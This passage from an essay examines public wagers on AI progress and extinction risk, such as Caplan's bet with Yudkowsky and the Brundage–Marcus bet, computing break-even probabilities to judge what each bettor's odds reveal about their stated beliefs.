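The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. Doubling $100 over 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Caplan said he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought higher rates were highly unlikely, but still "vastly more likely" than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

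His break-even point depends on the real return r that he could have earned elsewhere. The chance of extinction at which he would do equally well by investing is

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

At a real return of 2%, the highest chance of extinction at which Caplan could accept the bet without expecting to lose is about 35%. This limit falls to about 17% at a 4% return and to zero at 5.5%. If he also saw a 10% chance that Yudkowsky would not pay, his limit at 2% would drop to about 28%. Caplan called the worry "fanciful", but someone who thought extinction had a one in four chance could have accepted the same terms.

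The bet provides even less information about Yudkowsky. Extinction would also cancel an ordinary bank loan, as Sumner pointed out when he asked whether he would still have to repay his mortgage. Anyone who could borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% above inflation would be better off doing so, whatever they believed about AI, so belief in doom alone doesn't explain why someone would borrow from Caplan.

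Yudkowsky gave a different explanation. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, having bet that the AI program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky asked him, half as a joke, to bet against AI destroying the world, hoping that Caplan's luck would save it. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance on my part".

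A smaller bet is better evidence of Yudkowsky's view of AI. A reader of Caplan's post wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average only if that outcome has less than a 1% chance. This fits his view that such an AI would almost certainly be fatal, although he could also have thought that nobody would build one.

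In 2026 Caplan made the same kind of bet with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. Caplan paid $250 and will get $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on January 1, 2030. That would double his money in less than four years, compared with 13 in the earlier bet, for a real return of at least 19% a year.

Colbourn had already accepted similar terms for a much larger sum. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, his opponent sent €10,000 to PauseAI and will get €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if Colbourn or an heir is alive at the end of 2027. The opponent put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. At a real interest rate of 2%, the terms would have suited almost anyone who put the total risk below about 46%.

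Someone in the comments, apparently Colbourn, said that he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. That is still less than the bet would cost him if the world survives, which is about 20% a year above inflation. He also wrote that he had made an exception on the deadline so that the first bet of its kind would happen, and that a bet against someone outside effective altruism would send a stronger signal. Publicity for a cause he considers urgent explains the bet better than the chance to spend money before the world ends.

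AI pessimists can take their own view seriously and still have good reasons to avoid heavy debt. Caplan thought that sincere pessimists would borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and remarked that he had never met one who claimed to be doing so. But someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction also sees a 50% chance of surviving with ruinous debts. Lenders also usually want monthly payments, so borrowers would have to repay some of the money even if the world did end.

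### What the bettors said and what they staked

The table compares statements from around the time of each bet with the chance each person needed to break even. It doesn't account for charity, delay or the value of money in an AI boom.

| Bettor | What they said | Risked / could win | Break-even chance of winning | Odds compared with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2002 | A machine would pass by 2029 | $10,000 / $10,000 | 50% | Nothing follows |
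| Caplan, against Barnett, 2023 | AI enthusiasm looked like "mass hysteria" | $500 / $500 | 50% | Milder |
| Brundage, 2024 | "Strong confidence" | $20,000 / $2,000 | 91% | Match |
| Marcus, 2024 | Readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds | $2,000 / $20,000 | 9% | Nothing follows |
| Litt, 2025 | Mocked the idea of AI as "better than you at everything" | $750 / $250 | 75% | Milder than his tone |
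| MacAskill, 2026 | No probability in the terms | $10,000 / $40,000 | 20% | Nothing follows |
| Moll, 2026 | Growth above 10% a year is "extremely unlikely" | $40,000 / $10,000 | 80% | Milder |

Caplan's case shows why mild odds are weak evidence of insincerity. Based on the grades he had expected by 2029, Barnett had only about an 11% chance of winning, so Caplan could have offered about 8 to 1 and still expected to break even. But Barnett was willing to bet at even odds, so Caplan had no reason to offer more. Because Barnett paid in advance, Caplan also needed only about a 37% chance of winning to break even.

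Moll probably also got better odds than he needed. He and Alex Imas called growth above 10% over 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely", so they should think 15% growth per person by the end of 2033 is even less likely. If the phrase means a chance of 5% or less, Moll could have given odds of 19 to 1. But he and Imas also wrote that the uncertainty was enormous and that "we are not making a forecast", which is much more cautious. Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution that, despite his slogan, he didn't think either side of the growth bet was "BSing."

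Brundage is the only bettor in the table whose odds required something close to certainty. He and Marcus called the bet a trackable test of Brundage's "previously stated views", and the odds were steep enough to make it one. Staking the same $20,000 at even odds would have required much less confidence and offered him ten times the winnings. His willingness to accept worse odds doesn't mean his confidence was justified.

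Marcus's willingness to risk $2,000 to win $20,000 is weak evidence of how confident he was that AI would fail. Someone who was 15% sure and someone who was 95% sure would both happily take that bet. His 2022 offer to bet Musk $100,000 at even odds is better evidence, though it covered different tasks with a later deadline, and Musk never accepted.

Litt's odds matched the content of his comments better than their tone. He gave Besiroglu up to a 25% chance of winning within five years, so he was hardly dismissing AI. The odds were a better guide to his view than his joke about AI smelling flowers. In his early 2026 statement, quoted by Marginal Revolution, he wrote that his misjudgment of AI had been clearer from the mood of his comments than from their content, which had been "largely cautious".

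### Two forecasts without a stake

A conversation from November 27, 2026 shows how two people could turn their stated probabilities into a bet, and why they might fail to. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel summarized their main disagreement as whether rapid self-improvement would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He wrote that Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

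If they bet at 35%, halfway between 20% and 50%, Kokotajlo would risk $35 to win $65, and each would expect to gain about $15. But Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, and $65 may be worth little to him if that happens. If his m is 0.25 and his probability is 50%, he needs odds of at least 4 to 1. If Erdil's m is 1 and his probability is 20%, he would offer at most 4 to 1. They could then agree only on 4 to 1, and neither would expect to gain from that bet.

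They could still bet if Erdil also thought that money would be worth a quarter as much after such an event. He would then be willing to offer odds of up to 16 to 1, since losing would hurt him less. Any odds between 4 to 1 and 16 to 1 would suit them both. An outsider who saw them bet at 10 to 1 would calculate an implied probability of 9%, less than half the probability either man had stated.

They would also have to agree on what to bet on. In the conversation, Erdil gave 10–20% over the next three years to something more specific, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research by many orders of magnitude with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. At 10%, he could offer 9 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Kokotajlo corrected Patel's description of his view, saying he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. Patel also wrote that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence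 in 2027, but Kokotajlo said only that AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research that year.

Erdil's own forecasts for 2027 would be easier to turn into bets. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that can fold laundry about as fast as a person. A bet on either could be settled in about a year, while money would probably still be worth something to both men.

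### Whether losing changed their minds

Caplan changed his mind about AI's abilities much more than about its effects. When GPT-4 got its first A, he called the software "the exception that proves the rule", which let him keep his rule about overhyped technology. He also sharply raised his odds that the next version of DALL·E could illustrate his third graphic novel. But in his bet with Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to change the world economy dramatically, Caplan still doubted that AI would do anything dramatic soon. He compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

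The bet with Karnofsky runs until the end of 2044, so he may keep that view for a long time without a bet forcing him to reconsider.

Barnett changed his view more. In 2023, his median date for AI transforming human life was still about 2047. In a later podcast with Erdil, he expected AI to drive substantial economic growth within 10 to 15 years, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Barnett's two forecasts measure different things, but he had clearly joined those arguing for faster change. Erdil argued for a slower timeline of 30 to 35 years or more.

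Litt had to revise his views less. He already thought that AI would eventually do first-rate mathematics, so losing mostly made him expect it sooner. He wrote in early 2026 that a few years made little difference to the long-term future of mathematical research.

The effect of losing a bet is hard to separate from the effect of the news that decided it. Erdil's forecast also moved, though he was not a party to any of these bets. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu discussed the view that AGI would take another three decades. By November 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040, 14 years away. Caplan, Barnett and Litt would probably have changed their minds about AI's abilities without a bet too, but they could more easily have kept quiet about it.
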